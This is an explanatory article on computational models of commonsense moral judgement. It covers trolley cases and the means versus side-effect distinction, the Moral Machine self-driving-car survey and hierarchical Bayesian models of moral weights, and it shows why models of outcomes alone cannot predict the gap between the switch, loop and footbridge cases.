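# Computational models of commonsense moral judgement and the role of means versus outcomes

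## Outcomes, means and side effects

Commonsense moral judgement is the moral judgement people make without any training in ethics, such as deciding that a lie was wrong, that a careless driver deserves blame, or that a doctor may stop a treatment. Psychologists study it mostly by describing a situation to people and recording their verdicts. A computational model of such judgement is an explicit rule, usually mathematical, that predicts the verdict from a description of the situation. Some of these models assign a number to each possible outcome of an action, such as a death or a rescue, and predict that people will favour the action with the better total.

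People also care how a result comes about. They tend to object more to killing one person as a means of saving others than to saving others in a way that kills one person as a side effect, even when the same number die. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this pattern since the 1960s, largely through hypothetical cases about a runaway trolley, and researchers now use the same cases to test computational models.

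### Three trolley cases

In this literature, a scenario is a described situation with a fixed set of possible actions. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the original trolley scenario in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, made the decision-maker a bystander at a switch and discussed two further cases. Psychologists now call the three cases switch, loop and footbridge. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented all three to 70,000 people in closely matched wording.

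Each version starts the same way. An empty boxcar is rolling out of control towards five people on the track, fast enough to kill anyone it hits. A man in blue is standing nearby and has only one way to intervene. If he does nothing, the five people die.

In the switch case, he can flip a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where one person is standing. The side track does not rejoin the main track, so the five are safe once the boxcar has turned off. The boxcar then hits and kills the one person, but the collision plays no part in saving the five.

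The loop case has the same switch, but the side track bends back towards the five. If that track were empty, the diverted boxcar would come round and still kill them. Instead, it hits the one person on the loop and stops. The path from action to rescue therefore runs through the switch, the diversion, the collision and the halt, in that order.

The footbridge case has no side track. The man in blue is on a bridge over the line, next to a large person who is heavy enough to slow the boxcar. He is too light to slow it by jumping himself, but he can push the large person off. The path goes from the push to the fall to the collision, which slows the boxcar before it reaches the five.

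An outcome is the state of the world that an action results in, such as who lives and who dies. The possible outcomes are the same in all three cases. If the man acts, one person dies and five live; otherwise, the five die and the one lives. Thomson calls the difference "a net saving of four lives". Yet participants in Awad and colleagues' study chose to act in 81%, 72% and 51% of responses respectively, averaged across countries.

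The narrow sense of "outcome", which covers only the number of lives lost and saved, is more useful than a wide sense that also includes how someone died. In the wide sense, "one person dead after a push" and "one person dead after a diversion" are different outcomes. The narrow sense lets us ask whether the number of lives lost and saved is enough to predict a verdict, while the wide sense settles that question by definition.

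### What makes something a means

A means is an event that the agent's plan needs to reach its goal. A side effect, which some psychologists call a "byproduct", is an event that the agent foresees but the plan does not need. In the footbridge case, the large person's collision with the boxcar is a means, whereas the collision in the switch case is a side effect.

Thomson's test for telling means from side effects is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent started to act. In the switch case he could, and without killing anyone, since the side track would be empty. In the loop and footbridge cases he could not, because nothing else would stop the boxcar. Thomson proposed needing the one person to be there only as a necessary condition for saying that the agent "uses" that person, and she doubted that using a person matters morally as much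 as others had claimed. The test still works well for sorting cases.

It also helps build cleaner comparisons. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) uses a loop scenario in which a heavy weight on the track behind the one person stops the trolley. The track still loops and the same number of people die, but the five would now survive even if nobody were on the loop, so the one person's death is a side effect rather than a means.

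A means can also be several causal steps away from the agent's initial action. Thomson considered an agent who wobbles a low handrail so that the man leaning on it topples into the trolley's path. She argued that the agent's means include everything he has to succeed in doing by wobbling the handrail, including toppling the man. This was her answer to the objection that he only wobbled a handrail, which wrongs nobody. Putting a lever or a trapdoor between the agent and the victim therefore does not turn a means into a side effect.

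Intention follows from the same analysis. On Foot's account, a person strictly intends his ends and the means he chooses to reach them, but not the consequences he merely foresees. Foot borrowed Jeremy Bentham's terms, calling the first "direct" intention and the second "oblique" intention. Strict intention differs from wanting, since someone can deeply regret a means and still adopt it. It also differs from knowing, since the man in blue knows in all three cases that the one person will die, so foresight cannot explain the difference between the cases.

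Foot illustrated the difference between the two cases by supposing that the man on the tram driver's chosen track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. The driver does not then jump off and "brain him with a crowbar", because his plan has already worked. She compared him with a judge who plans to calm a murderous mob by having an innocent man executed. If that man proves hard to hang, the judge has to find some other way to kill him.

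The loop case is more complicated than this suggests, because the plan needs the boxcar to hit someone heavy enough to stop it but does not strictly need that person to die. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues accept this consequence in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, where the agent in the loop case intends the hitting but not the killing. Foot saw the danger in separating events this finely. She imagined potholers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave, who blow him out with dynamite and then explain that they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought the two events were much too close for the excuse to work, but admitted that it is hard to say how close is too close. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by asking about the harmful event as a whole. If the plan needs the collision and the collision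 kills the person, they count the harm as a means.

The distinction between means and side effects also applies outside life-and-death cases. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention someone who creates a little pollution while driving to pick up groceries. The exhaust is a side effect, because the driver could do the shopping just as well with a perfectly clean engine. Suppose a second driver leaves the engine running under a neighbour's window so that the fumes will force a noisy party indoors. The amount of exhaust could be the same, but these fumes are a means, because the plan would fail with a clean engine.

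### Action, omission and contact

The switch and footbridge cases differ in more than the role of the collision, since only the man in the footbridge case touches his victim. A third contrast, between doing harm and letting it happen, often gets mixed up with these two. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated the three by writing pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect at a time. Four of their characters, who all face a boxcar heading for five people, illustrate the method.

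| Character | What he does | Action or omission | Role of the harm | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, slowing it | Action | Means | No |
| Jeff | Leaves alone a lever that would keep the man from dropping in front of the boxcar | Omission | Means | No |
| Frank | Pushes the man off the footbridge in front of the boxcar | Action | Means | Yes |
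| Dennis | Pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there | Action | Side effect | No |

Jeff, Frank and Dennis each differ from Evan in only one column. Evan and Dennis both pull a lever and neither touches anyone, so if people judge them differently, neither contact nor the difference between acting and refraining can be the cause.

A person can intend harm without doing it. Jeff does nothing, yet he needs the man to fall. Foot made the same point with a beggar whom people decide not to feed because they want a body for medical research. They let him die, and they aim at his death. Her tram driver, by contrast, kills a man without aiming to. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, later crossed the two distinctions in a story about a burglar running from a policeman, in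 which a barrel hits a bystander. In one version, the burglar needs the injury because it forces the policeman to stop and help. In the other, the barrel makes the policeman dive aside and only incidentally hits the bystander. In either version, the burglar can knock the barrel over or fail to stop it falling.

Contact also combines several factors. Greene and colleagues distinguished personal force from touching the victim and standing near him. Personal force is present when the agent's muscles supply the force that acts directly on the victim. Pushing a man off the bridge with a pole involves personal force without touch. Dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch involves neither, whether the switch is beside him or far away. In all these cases the man's body stops the trolley, so his death is a means. Greene and colleagues also wrote a scenario in which the agent uses personal force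 but the harm is a side effect, because he has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time and knocks someone off on the way.

The gap between switch and footbridge, the most famous result in the field, is therefore weak evidence about means alone, because the two cases differ in two ways. Comparing switch with loop is better for this purpose, and comparing loop with and without the weight is better still.

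### What people are judging

Researchers put different questions about the same scenario, and the answers are not interchangeable.

A permissibility judgement is a verdict on whether an action is morally allowed. Cushman and colleagues collected these judgements on a seven-point scale, with "Forbidden" at 1, "Permissible" at 4 and "Obligatory" at 7. Thomson had noticed the difference between the two upper labels in conversation. Everyone she asked about the tram driver said that he may turn onto the other track, but only some said that he must. Awad and colleagues instead asked, "What should the man in blue do?" A participant who thinks that both courses are allowed still has to pick one and may choose to do nothing, so the share of people who choose to act can differ from the share who find acting permissible.

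Blame and punishment concern the person more than the act. Cushman and Young give the example of two drunk drivers, one of whom hits a tree while the other hits and kills a girl. People tend to judge the two drivers' behaviour about equally wrong, but to want a much heavier punishment for the second. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) found that judgements of wrongness or permissibility depend mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, whereas blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm.

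Foot had another way of separating how bad an agent is from whether the act is permissible. She described merchants who sell cooking oil that they know to be poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to get more work. Only the gravediggers need people to die. Both groups are murderers, and supporters of the distinction between means and side effects need not think the merchants any better. Earning a living could not justify the deaths, whether they were a means or a side effect. Supporters claim only that the distinction sometimes determines whether an act is permissible.

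Asking people about their own choices also differs from asking them to judge someone else's. *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments* reports a footbridge dilemma experiment that replaced the character Frank with "you" and asked participants whether they should harm one individual to save five strangers. A person could consistently believe that a stranger may push the man and that they would never do so themselves.

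### Describing judgements and predicting them

A survey of verdicts supports descriptive claims about how people judge, rather than normative claims about how they ought to judge or what is permissible. The two are easy to confuse in trolley cases because both kinds of inquiry use them. Bartels (2008) notes that philosophers develop normative arguments from such dilemmas, while researchers use people's responses to build descriptive accounts. The same sentence can even express either kind of claim. "Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect" is a moral thesis when a defender of the doctrine of double effect asserts it, and a psychological hypothesis when Cushman and colleagues test it on volunteers. Evidence that nearly everyone judges in line with it would confirm the hypothesis but leave the thesis open, since nearly everyone might be mistaken.

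People's moral verdicts can follow a pattern even when nobody reasons from a rule that states it. Cushman and Young use "distinction" for any factor that influences judgement, by whatever route, and "principle" for an explicit rule that a person consciously applies. A model that predicts verdicts well has captured distinctions, but it may or may not reach its verdicts the way people do.

The computational models here are descriptive in this sense. A model of this kind has three parts: a way of writing the scenario down, a rule, and a number that comes out. One of the simplest is a version that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built for comparison with their own fuller account. It looks only at Δ, the expected number of lives saved minus the number lost, and gives the probability that a person will find the action permissible:

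P(permissible) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × Δ))

When the action saves as many people as it kills, Δ is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 0.5. The probability rises towards 1 as the balance of lives improves and falls towards 0 as it worsens, and the constant 0.3 sets how steeply it changes. The formula is more precise than the remark that "people care about saving lives" because it gives a specific probability for every scenario, which researchers can compare with people's answers.

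In the switch, loop and footbridge cases, Δ is 5 − 1 = 4, so the formula gives 0.77 for all three. The three predictions would still be the same if the constant were changed, because the formula's only input is the number of lives.

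## Moral preferences as probabilities over scenarios

A formula that counts only lives gives the same probability whether the person who dies is a child, a doctor or an escaped criminal. Richer models describe each outcome by several features, such as the ages of the people who survive, and give each feature a moral weight that measures how much it affects a person's choice. Estimating many weights requires data on many choices, and a website about self-driving cars has collected millions.

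### The Moral Machine

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Each scenario shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, one group of up to five characters dies. If it swerves, that group survives and another group dies. Visitors answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, a project page from Iyad Rahwan's laboratory on Rahwan.me, puts the eventual total above 100 million.

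The site's 20 characters include men and women of different ages, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, athletes, large people, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 scenarios. Twelve of them focus on six contrasts, with two for each: people against pets, higher against lower social status, women against men, younger against older, fitter against less fit, and more characters against fewer. The remaining scenario is entirely random. The site also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together these choices allow about 26 million scenarios, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

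Awad and colleagues explain in the supplement that they ruled out some pairings. For example, no scenario is a choice between two groups of passengers, because that would take a second car. The site also had a separate mode with the switch, footbridge and loop cases, but Awad and colleagues do not analyse its data in the paper.

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers one attribute at a time. For age, they took the probability that respondents spared the younger characters and subtracted the probability that they spared the older ones, averaging over everything else in the scenario, which gave a difference of 0.49. The age scenarios they analysed always set younger characters against older ones, so the two probabilities must add up to about 1, and respondents therefore spared the younger group roughly three times in four. Preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were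 also strong. The preference for staying on course was weak, with a difference of 0.06, or about 53 choices in 100 against 47.

The scenarios are simpler than real accidents because every death and every character's identity is certain. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. Their respondents also chose to visit the site, so the sample may not match the population of any country.

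The forced choice is a more serious problem, because someone who thinks that all human lives count equally cannot say so and has to save one group anyway. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this trolley-type format produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. If they are right, weights estimated from the data describe how people choose when they have to favour someone, which may differ from the rules people would want cars to follow.

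### From characters to a choice probability

An average over millions of people cannot predict what one person will choose when several attributes favour different choices. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that takes a Moral Machine scenario as input and outputs the probability that a particular respondent will choose to swerve.

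The model represents each outcome as a list of numbers, the character vector Θ. Θ₁ describes who survives if the car swerves, and Θ₀ who survives if it stays on course. Twenty of the 24 entries in each vector count the survivors of each character type, and the other four record circumstances, such as how many survivors were crossing on a red light.

A table of ones and zeros, A, then translates characters into 18 abstract features:

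F(Θ) = AΘ

A one in the table means a character has a feature. A female doctor therefore adds 1 to "human", 1 to "female" and 1 to "doctor", while two old men and an old woman together add 3 to "human", 3 to "old", 2 to "male" and 1 to "female". In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) rebuilt the model for simulated respondents and listed all 18 features. These include traits such as "young", "fit" and "criminal", as well as being a passenger, crossing legally, crossing illegally, and whether the car intervenes by swerving.

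The translation lets a choice about one character improve predictions about others. If a respondent saves a female doctor over an ordinary man, the choice is some evidence of how much weight the respondent puts on doctors and on women. Those weights also apply to characters the respondent has not yet seen, such as a male doctor or a female athlete.

The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features:

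u(Θ) = w · F(Θ)

Here w is the list of a person's moral weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles", but they are numbers rather than rules that anyone consciously applies. Using a simple sum is a strong assumption, because it means that a third child counts as much as the first, and that being a doctor adds the same amount whether the doctor is in the car or jaywalking in front of it.

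The last step compares the two outcomes and turns the difference into a choice probability:

U = u(Θ₁) − u(Θ₀)

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

This S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid, and it was also part of the formula that gave 0.77 for all three trolley cases. The probability is 0.5 when U is 0, 0.73 when U is 1 and 0.95 when U is 3. Anything the two outcomes have in common cancels out. The size of the weights sets the steepness of the curve, so the formula needs no separate constant for it. Doubling every weight leaves the favoured option unchanged but moves the probability further from 0.5.

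Suppose that three pedestrians are crossing on red in front of a car with two passengers. Swerving saves the pedestrians and kills the passengers, and staying on course does the reverse. Ana, an imaginary respondent, has a weight of 0.8 for each person saved, −0.2 for each person who was crossing on red, and 0 for everything else. Her utilities are:

u(swerve) = 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8

u(stay) = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6

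The difference is 0.2, so the probability of swerving is 0.55. Ben also has a weight of 0.8 per person, but a harsher weight of −0.5 for each person who crosses on red. Swerving is then worth 0.9 to him and staying is still worth 1.6, so the probability that he swerves is 0.33. The average of the two probabilities is 0.44.

### Individual weights and the group norm

Real respondents do not come with known weights, and one session reveals little about them. It contains 13 choices between two options, while the model has 18 weights for each person, so many different sets of weights could explain one person's answers equally well. Kim and colleagues' solution is to estimate the individuals and their group together in a hierarchical Bayesian model:

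wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

The formula means that the weights of person i come from a normal distribution, a bell curve extended to 18 dimensions. Its centre, w^g, is the group norm, which is the average of the moral weights in a group such as a country, culture or region.

The covariance matrix Σ^g describes how the group's members differ. Its diagonal entries are variances, and a large variance for "illegal crossing" would mean that they disagree a lot about jaywalkers. The other entries are covariances, which describe how weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that puts a high value on infants to put a high value on pregnancy too.

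Covariances let the model estimate a respondent's weights on features she has not yet judged. Suppose the weights on infancy and pregnancy each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If a respondent's weight on infancy is 1 above the group norm, the best estimate of her weight on pregnancy is 0.6 above the norm, even if none of her scenarios included a pregnant woman.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values before seeing any data. It then raises the probability of values that explain the data well and lowers the probability of those that explain it badly. The result is the posterior. In Kim and colleagues' model, it covers everyone's weights, the group norm and the covariance matrix at once:

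P(w, w^g, Σ^g | Θ, Y) ∝ P(Θ, Y | w) × P(w | w^g, Σ^g) × P(w^g) × P(Σ^g)

Y stands for the respondents' choices, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which is the product of the sigmoid probabilities of all the choices, p for a decision to swerve and 1 − p for a decision to stay. The second factor favours individual weights that are close to the group norm, and Σ^g determines how far people usually stray from it. The last two factors are the priors. Kim and colleagues centred the prior for the group norm on zero, so the analysis starts with no preference for any feature. For the covariances they used a standard prior that mildly favours weak correlations.

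When someone has answered few questions, the estimates of their weights stay close to the group norm. A run of answers that does not fit the norm moves the estimates away from it and shifts the norm slightly.

Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 99 respondents from Denmark, who had made 1,287 decisions in total. They estimated one Danish group norm, one covariance matrix and a separate set of weights for each respondent. They plotted the weights of three respondents, which differed from one another.

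### Three things a probability can describe

Ana's 0.55 describes inconsistency within one person. If she could face the same scenario afresh 100 times, she would swerve in about 55 of them, so the best prediction, that she will swerve, would be wrong about 45% of the time. This randomness comes from the sigmoid and would remain even if researchers knew her weights exactly. In simulations by Wiedeman and colleagues, a predictor that had every respondent's true weights still made mistakes because the simulated choices were random. When they changed the simulation so that each respondent always took the more probable option, the same predictor was right every time.

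The average of 0.44 also reflects Ana and Ben's disagreement about how much crossing on red should count. A survey that shows each person a scenario only once cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. About 44% of respondents would choose to swerve whether everyone had a 0.44 probability of choosing it or 44% of people always chose it and the rest never did.

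Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two cases. If everyone had a 0.44 probability of swerving, people would repeat their first answer only about 51% of the time (0.44² + 0.56²). If 44% always swerved and the rest never did, they would repeat it every time. A population of half Anas and half Bens would repeat it about 53% of the time, so most of the variation in its answers would come from individuals being inconsistent.

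The Moral Machine almost never repeats a scenario, so Kim and colleagues' model has to infer a person's inconsistency from how well one set of weights fits their answers to different scenarios. A respondent who strictly follows a rule that cannot be expressed with the model's 18 features will therefore look inconsistent.

The group norm does not give the group's average probability either. Suppose one person has a utility difference of 4 and another has a difference of 0. Their probabilities of swerving are 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. Someone halfway between them, with a difference of 2, has a probability of 0.88. The two results differ because the sigmoid flattens near 0 and 1.

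A probability can also describe the modeller's uncertainty. If a new respondent is equally likely to have Ana's weights or Ben's, the prediction for her is again 0.44, although her true probability of swerving is either 0.55 or 0.33. If she then chooses to swerve, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she has Ana's weights from 0.50 to about 0.62, and the prediction for the same scenario rises to 0.47. With enough answers, it would settle near 0.55 or 0.33. More data can therefore remove the modeller's uncertainty, but not the inconsistency in Ana's choices or her disagreement with Ben.

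### Tests on new judgements

Kim and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 randomly chosen respondents who had finished at least one session. They estimated the weights from each person's first eight decisions and predicted the next five. They repeated the test with samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 respondents, so the number of training decisions ranged from 32 to 1,024. The full model treated each sample as a single group.

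They compared it with three simpler models, each of which leaves something out.

| Model | What the weights apply to | Whose weights they are | Group level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | Individual characters and circumstances | One set for everybody | None |
| Shared feature weights | Abstract features | One set for everybody | None |
| Separate feature weights | Abstract features | One set per respondent | None |
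| Full model | Abstract features | One set per respondent | Group norm and covariances |

The full model and the two models with shared weights became more accurate as the samples grew. The model with separate weights did not improve, because it learns nothing about one person from another's answers.

Kim and colleagues interpret each difference in accuracy between models as the gain from one modelling choice. Comparing shared character weights with shared feature weights shows the gain from abstraction, since a few features are easier to estimate than a separate value for every character. Comparing shared feature weights with the full model shows the gain from allowing people to differ, and comparing separate feature weights with the full model shows the gain from learning about individuals through their group.

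The full model has both a group norm and covariances, and the simpler models have neither, so these comparisons cannot show whether the covariances help on their own. Accuracy measures only how often people chose the option the model favoured. A correct prediction gets the same credit at a probability of 0.55 as at 0.95, so accuracy does not test whether choices with a predicted probability of 0.55 happen 55% of the time. Each sample was a random selection of visitors rather than people from one society, so the result shows that pooling respondents helps, but not that the model has found the shared values of a real community.

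The assumption that weights follow a normal distribution could also be wrong. Wiedeman and colleagues tested it by simulating populations whose weights had the same averages and covariances but were skewed to different degrees. A neural network outperformed the hierarchical model when the weights were not normal, even though the hierarchical model was given the population's true average and covariances. The network's success came from learning about the group, and fine-tuning it on eight answers from each individual made no significant difference. But all the simulated respondents chose by Kim and colleagues' sigmoid rule, so the comparison cannot show whether real people do.

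It is hard to see why a neural network makes a particular prediction. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose using neural networks to guide the design of cognitive models. They applied an iterative procedure to the Moral Machine data and arrived at a model that predicts well but is simple enough to explain people's decisions.

Kim and colleagues did not use response times to estimate the weights, so response times provide a different kind of test. People tend to take longer to choose between two options when the evidence for either is weak. If the model correctly estimates how close two outcomes are for a person, it should also predict when that person hesitates.

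Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgements from 1,727 respondents in the United States and dropped any that took longer than two minutes. For each remaining judgement they calculated |p − 0.5|, the distance between the predicted probability and an even split, as a measure of certainty. Ana's certainty in the example is 0.05 and Ben's is 0.17, so Ben should answer faster. Respondents did answer faster when the calculated certainty was higher.

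This supports the idea that a probability near 0.5 often reflects a close call for the person making the choice. It is not conclusive, because scenarios with many different characters may simply take longer to read. A predicted probability can also be near 0.5 because the model has too little information about a respondent, which does not make the choice harder for her.

### Where the weights might come from

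Kim and colleagues took their framework from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), a paper on how children acquire moral weights. Children see relatively few moral decisions, mostly by people close to them, yet they grow up able to judge conflicts between strangers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that children learn general weights instead of copying particular actions.

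In this theory, the weights apply to relationships between people rather than to traits such as age. A completely selfish agent's utility is just its own welfare. A less selfish agent also gives some value to the utility of others:

U¹ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × U⁰ᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × U⁰ⱼ

U⁰ᵢ is the welfare of person i, and U¹ᵢ is that person's utility when it includes their concern for other people. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much person i cares about others compared with themselves, and αᵢⱼ sets how much they care about person j in particular. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the calculation recursive because one person's utility includes other people's utilities.

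Nobody could learn a separate α for every person in the world, so the theory builds each one from a few general principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + the sum of i's weights on the principles that apply to i and j

Five principles describe possible reasons for valuing another person: the two are kin, they belong to the same group, they have helped each other directly, they belong to the same wider community of cooperators, or the other is simply a person. A sixth principle covers the weight people place on themselves. The term φᵢⱼ stands for any personal attachment that the principles do not explain.

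Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.5 on kin and 0.1 on all people, and no other principle or attachment applies. A cousin then gets an α of 0.6 and a stranger gets 0.1. This person would prefer to help the stranger only if the stranger gained more than six times as much as the cousin.

Choices are probabilistic here too. The agent works out the expected utility of each action by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The probability of choosing action a is then:

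P(a) = e^(β × EU(a)) / the sum of e^(β × EU) over all available actions

EU is expected utility, and β controls how reliably the agent picks the action with the highest EU. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when β is large, the agent almost always picks the best one. With only two actions, the formula reduces to the sigmoid of β times the difference in their expected utilities. Kim and colleagues' rule is the special case where β is 1 and every outcome is certain.

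To learn from other people, a child has to infer the weights that would explain their choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian inference for this, with each person's weights varying around a group norm. They left out the covariances between weights, which Kim and colleagues later added.

They tested the idea on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner mostly observed its own family and group, and quickly and accurately inferred their weights. Its estimates for members of the other group, whom it rarely saw, remained much less certain.

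Knowing what other people value does not settle what the learner should value. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest two motives that could do so. The first, which they call external alignment, is a desire to share the values of the people one cares about. A learner L chooses the weights that maximise:

U(external) = −Σᵢ αLᵢ × Σₚ (wLᵖ − wᵢᵖ)²

The inner sum runs over the principles p and measures how far the learner's weights are from those of person i. The outer sum gives more importance to the people whom the learner values more. A child who is at first attached only to a caregiver will move towards the caregiver's weights. If these include a high weight on the group, the child will begin to value its other members and move slightly towards their weights too. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with almost the same weights as the caregiver, while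 those with a weak attachment ended up close to the group average.

External alignment can spread values through a society or blend them together, but it cannot create a concern for outsiders that nobody yet has. For this the theory has a second motive, internal alignment, which is a desire to make one's principles agree with one's feelings about particular people:

U(internal) = −Σᵢ (αLᵢ − Σₚ wLᵖ × fᵖ(L, i))²

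The term fᵖ(L, i) is 1 if principle p applies to the learner and person i, and 0 otherwise. The formula penalises any gap between how much the learner values someone, attachment included, and how much the learner's principles alone would justify. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a homophobic father who discovers that his own child is gay. He now values the child more than his principles justify. He can close the gap by giving less weight to the division between groups and more weight to all people, or by loving his child less.

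Internal alignment made a large difference in simulations of many generations. The agents began with high weights on kin and their own group, and in each generation a fixed share of them became attached to someone new. When these attachments formed at random across the society, a share of 5% changed little. At 15%, the society moved completely towards impartial values, but only after many generations, and at 25% impartial values were dominant after three. When agents became attached mainly to people they often met, who usually belonged to their own group, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake the narrower ones, even at 25%. Without internal alignment, the average weights hardly changed, however many attachments the agents formed.

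Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran simulations rather than experiments with children, so their results show what would follow if people learned this way, but not whether people do. They describe their particular implementation as unlikely to be fully correct, and they leave to future work any principle of the form "do not intend X" that applies regardless of the consequences. Kim and colleagues' tests support the parts of the theory that concern weighted choices and learning about individuals through a group, but do not test how anyone acquires weights from a caregiver or changes them after forming an attachment.

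## What a model of outcomes alone leaves out

Kim and colleagues' model distinguishes doctors from children and jaywalkers from people crossing on green, but it does not represent whether a death was necessary for a plan to work or only a side effect. Better estimates of the weights cannot fix this, because the model's inputs do not include that information.

### Why equal outcomes force equal predictions

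Take two scenarios, A and B, in which a person can either act or refrain. Let F₁ stand for the features of the outcome of acting, and F₀ for the features of the outcome of refraining. Suppose both are the same in the two scenarios:

F₁(A) = F₁(B) and F₀(A) = F₀(B)

The difference in utility between acting and refraining must then be the same too, whatever the weights w are:

U(A) = w · F₁(A) − w · F₀(A) = w · F₁(B) − w · F₀(B) = U(B)

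The sigmoid turns equal differences into equal probabilities, so the model gives acting the same choice probability in A as in B.

Since the proof holds for any weights, it holds for every respondent, and for any average over respondents or over guesses about one respondent's weights. It does not depend on the weighted sum or the sigmoid, because any fixed rule with F₁ and F₀ as its only inputs, even a neural network with millions of parameters, gives the same answer when those inputs are the same. A modeller could avoid this result by using different weights for A and B, but a model that needs new weights for each scenario cannot predict verdicts on scenarios nobody has judged.

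In both the switch and loop cases, acting leaves five people alive and one dead, and refraining does the reverse. A model of outcomes alone must therefore predict the same approval rate for both. In Awad and colleagues' study of 42 countries, however, 81% of responses favoured acting in the switch case and 72% in the loop case. The best single prediction is 76.5%, which is 4.5 points off in each case. If the footbridge case is included, where 51% favoured acting, the best single prediction is 68%, which is 13 points too low for switch and 17 points too high for footbridge.

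Accuracy would not reveal these errors. On these averages, a narrow majority favoured acting even in the footbridge case, so a model that gives 68% to all three cases and one that gives the exact percentages would both predict "act" every time.

### Features that do not describe the outcome

Kim and colleagues' model covers more than outcomes. Four of the 18 features in Wiedeman and colleagues' list describe something other than the survivors themselves. "Passenger" records where they were, "legal" and "illegal" record how they were crossing, and "intervene" records what the car does.

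"Intervene" can represent a general reluctance to act, but not an objection to harming someone as a means. It is always 1 for swerving and 0 for staying on course, so its weight only adds a constant to U. Suppose someone has a weight of 0.8 for each life and −1 for intervening. In the switch case, U is 5 × 0.8 − 0.8 − 1 = 2.2, and the probability of acting is 0.90, compared with 0.96 without the penalty. Flipping a switch and pushing someone are both interventions, so the same penalty applies in the loop and footbridge cases, and the model gives 0.90 for those as well.

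The model could give a different answer for the footbridge case, but for the irrelevant reason that the person on the bridge is large, and "large" is one of the 18 features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted a related model to Moral Machine data and inferred a lower weight for a large man than for a man of ordinary build. With weights like these, the model would predict that people are more willing to sacrifice the person on the bridge than the person on the side track, when in fact they are less willing.

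The Moral Machine's scenarios could not have corrected this mistake. Awad and colleagues list nine factors that the site varied, and none of them is whether someone dies as a means. By Thomson's test, every death in the scenarios is a side effect, because nobody's death is needed to save anyone else. If the pedestrians in the other lane vanished, the car could still swerve and spare the group in front of it. In scenarios where swerving kills the passengers, an empty car could swerve just as well.

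### Adding a feature for means

Adding a nineteenth feature, "harmed as a means", would let the model reproduce the gap between switch and loop, but not the footbridge result. If we treat the 42-country averages as the choices of one typical person, 81% for switch corresponds to a U of 1.45 and 72% for loop to a U of 0.94, so the new feature would have a weight of −0.51. The footbridge case also involves harm as a means, so the model would predict 72% there too. Lowering the prediction to 51% would require another feature, perhaps personal force, with a weight of −0.90.

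The model now fits all three cases exactly, but it has three adjustable numbers for three percentages, so it could have fitted almost any results. The fit will not count as evidence until the model also predicts verdicts on new scenarios. The Moral Machine cannot supply those scenarios, because the new feature would be 0 for every option in its data. The feature's weight would therefore not affect the probability of any choice. Kim and colleagues' method starts from a prior centred on zero, so its best estimate of this weight would still be zero after millions of decisions.

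A harder problem is deciding when the feature applies. In Kim and colleagues' table of features, a female doctor counts as a doctor in every scenario. Whether someone is used as a means cannot be looked up this way, because the character vector Θ is the same in the switch and loop cases, so any function of Θ has the same value in both. Besides a new row in the table, the model needs a richer description of the scenario, including the shape of the track and what stops the boxcar, and a procedure for working out from that description whether the plan depends on the collision.

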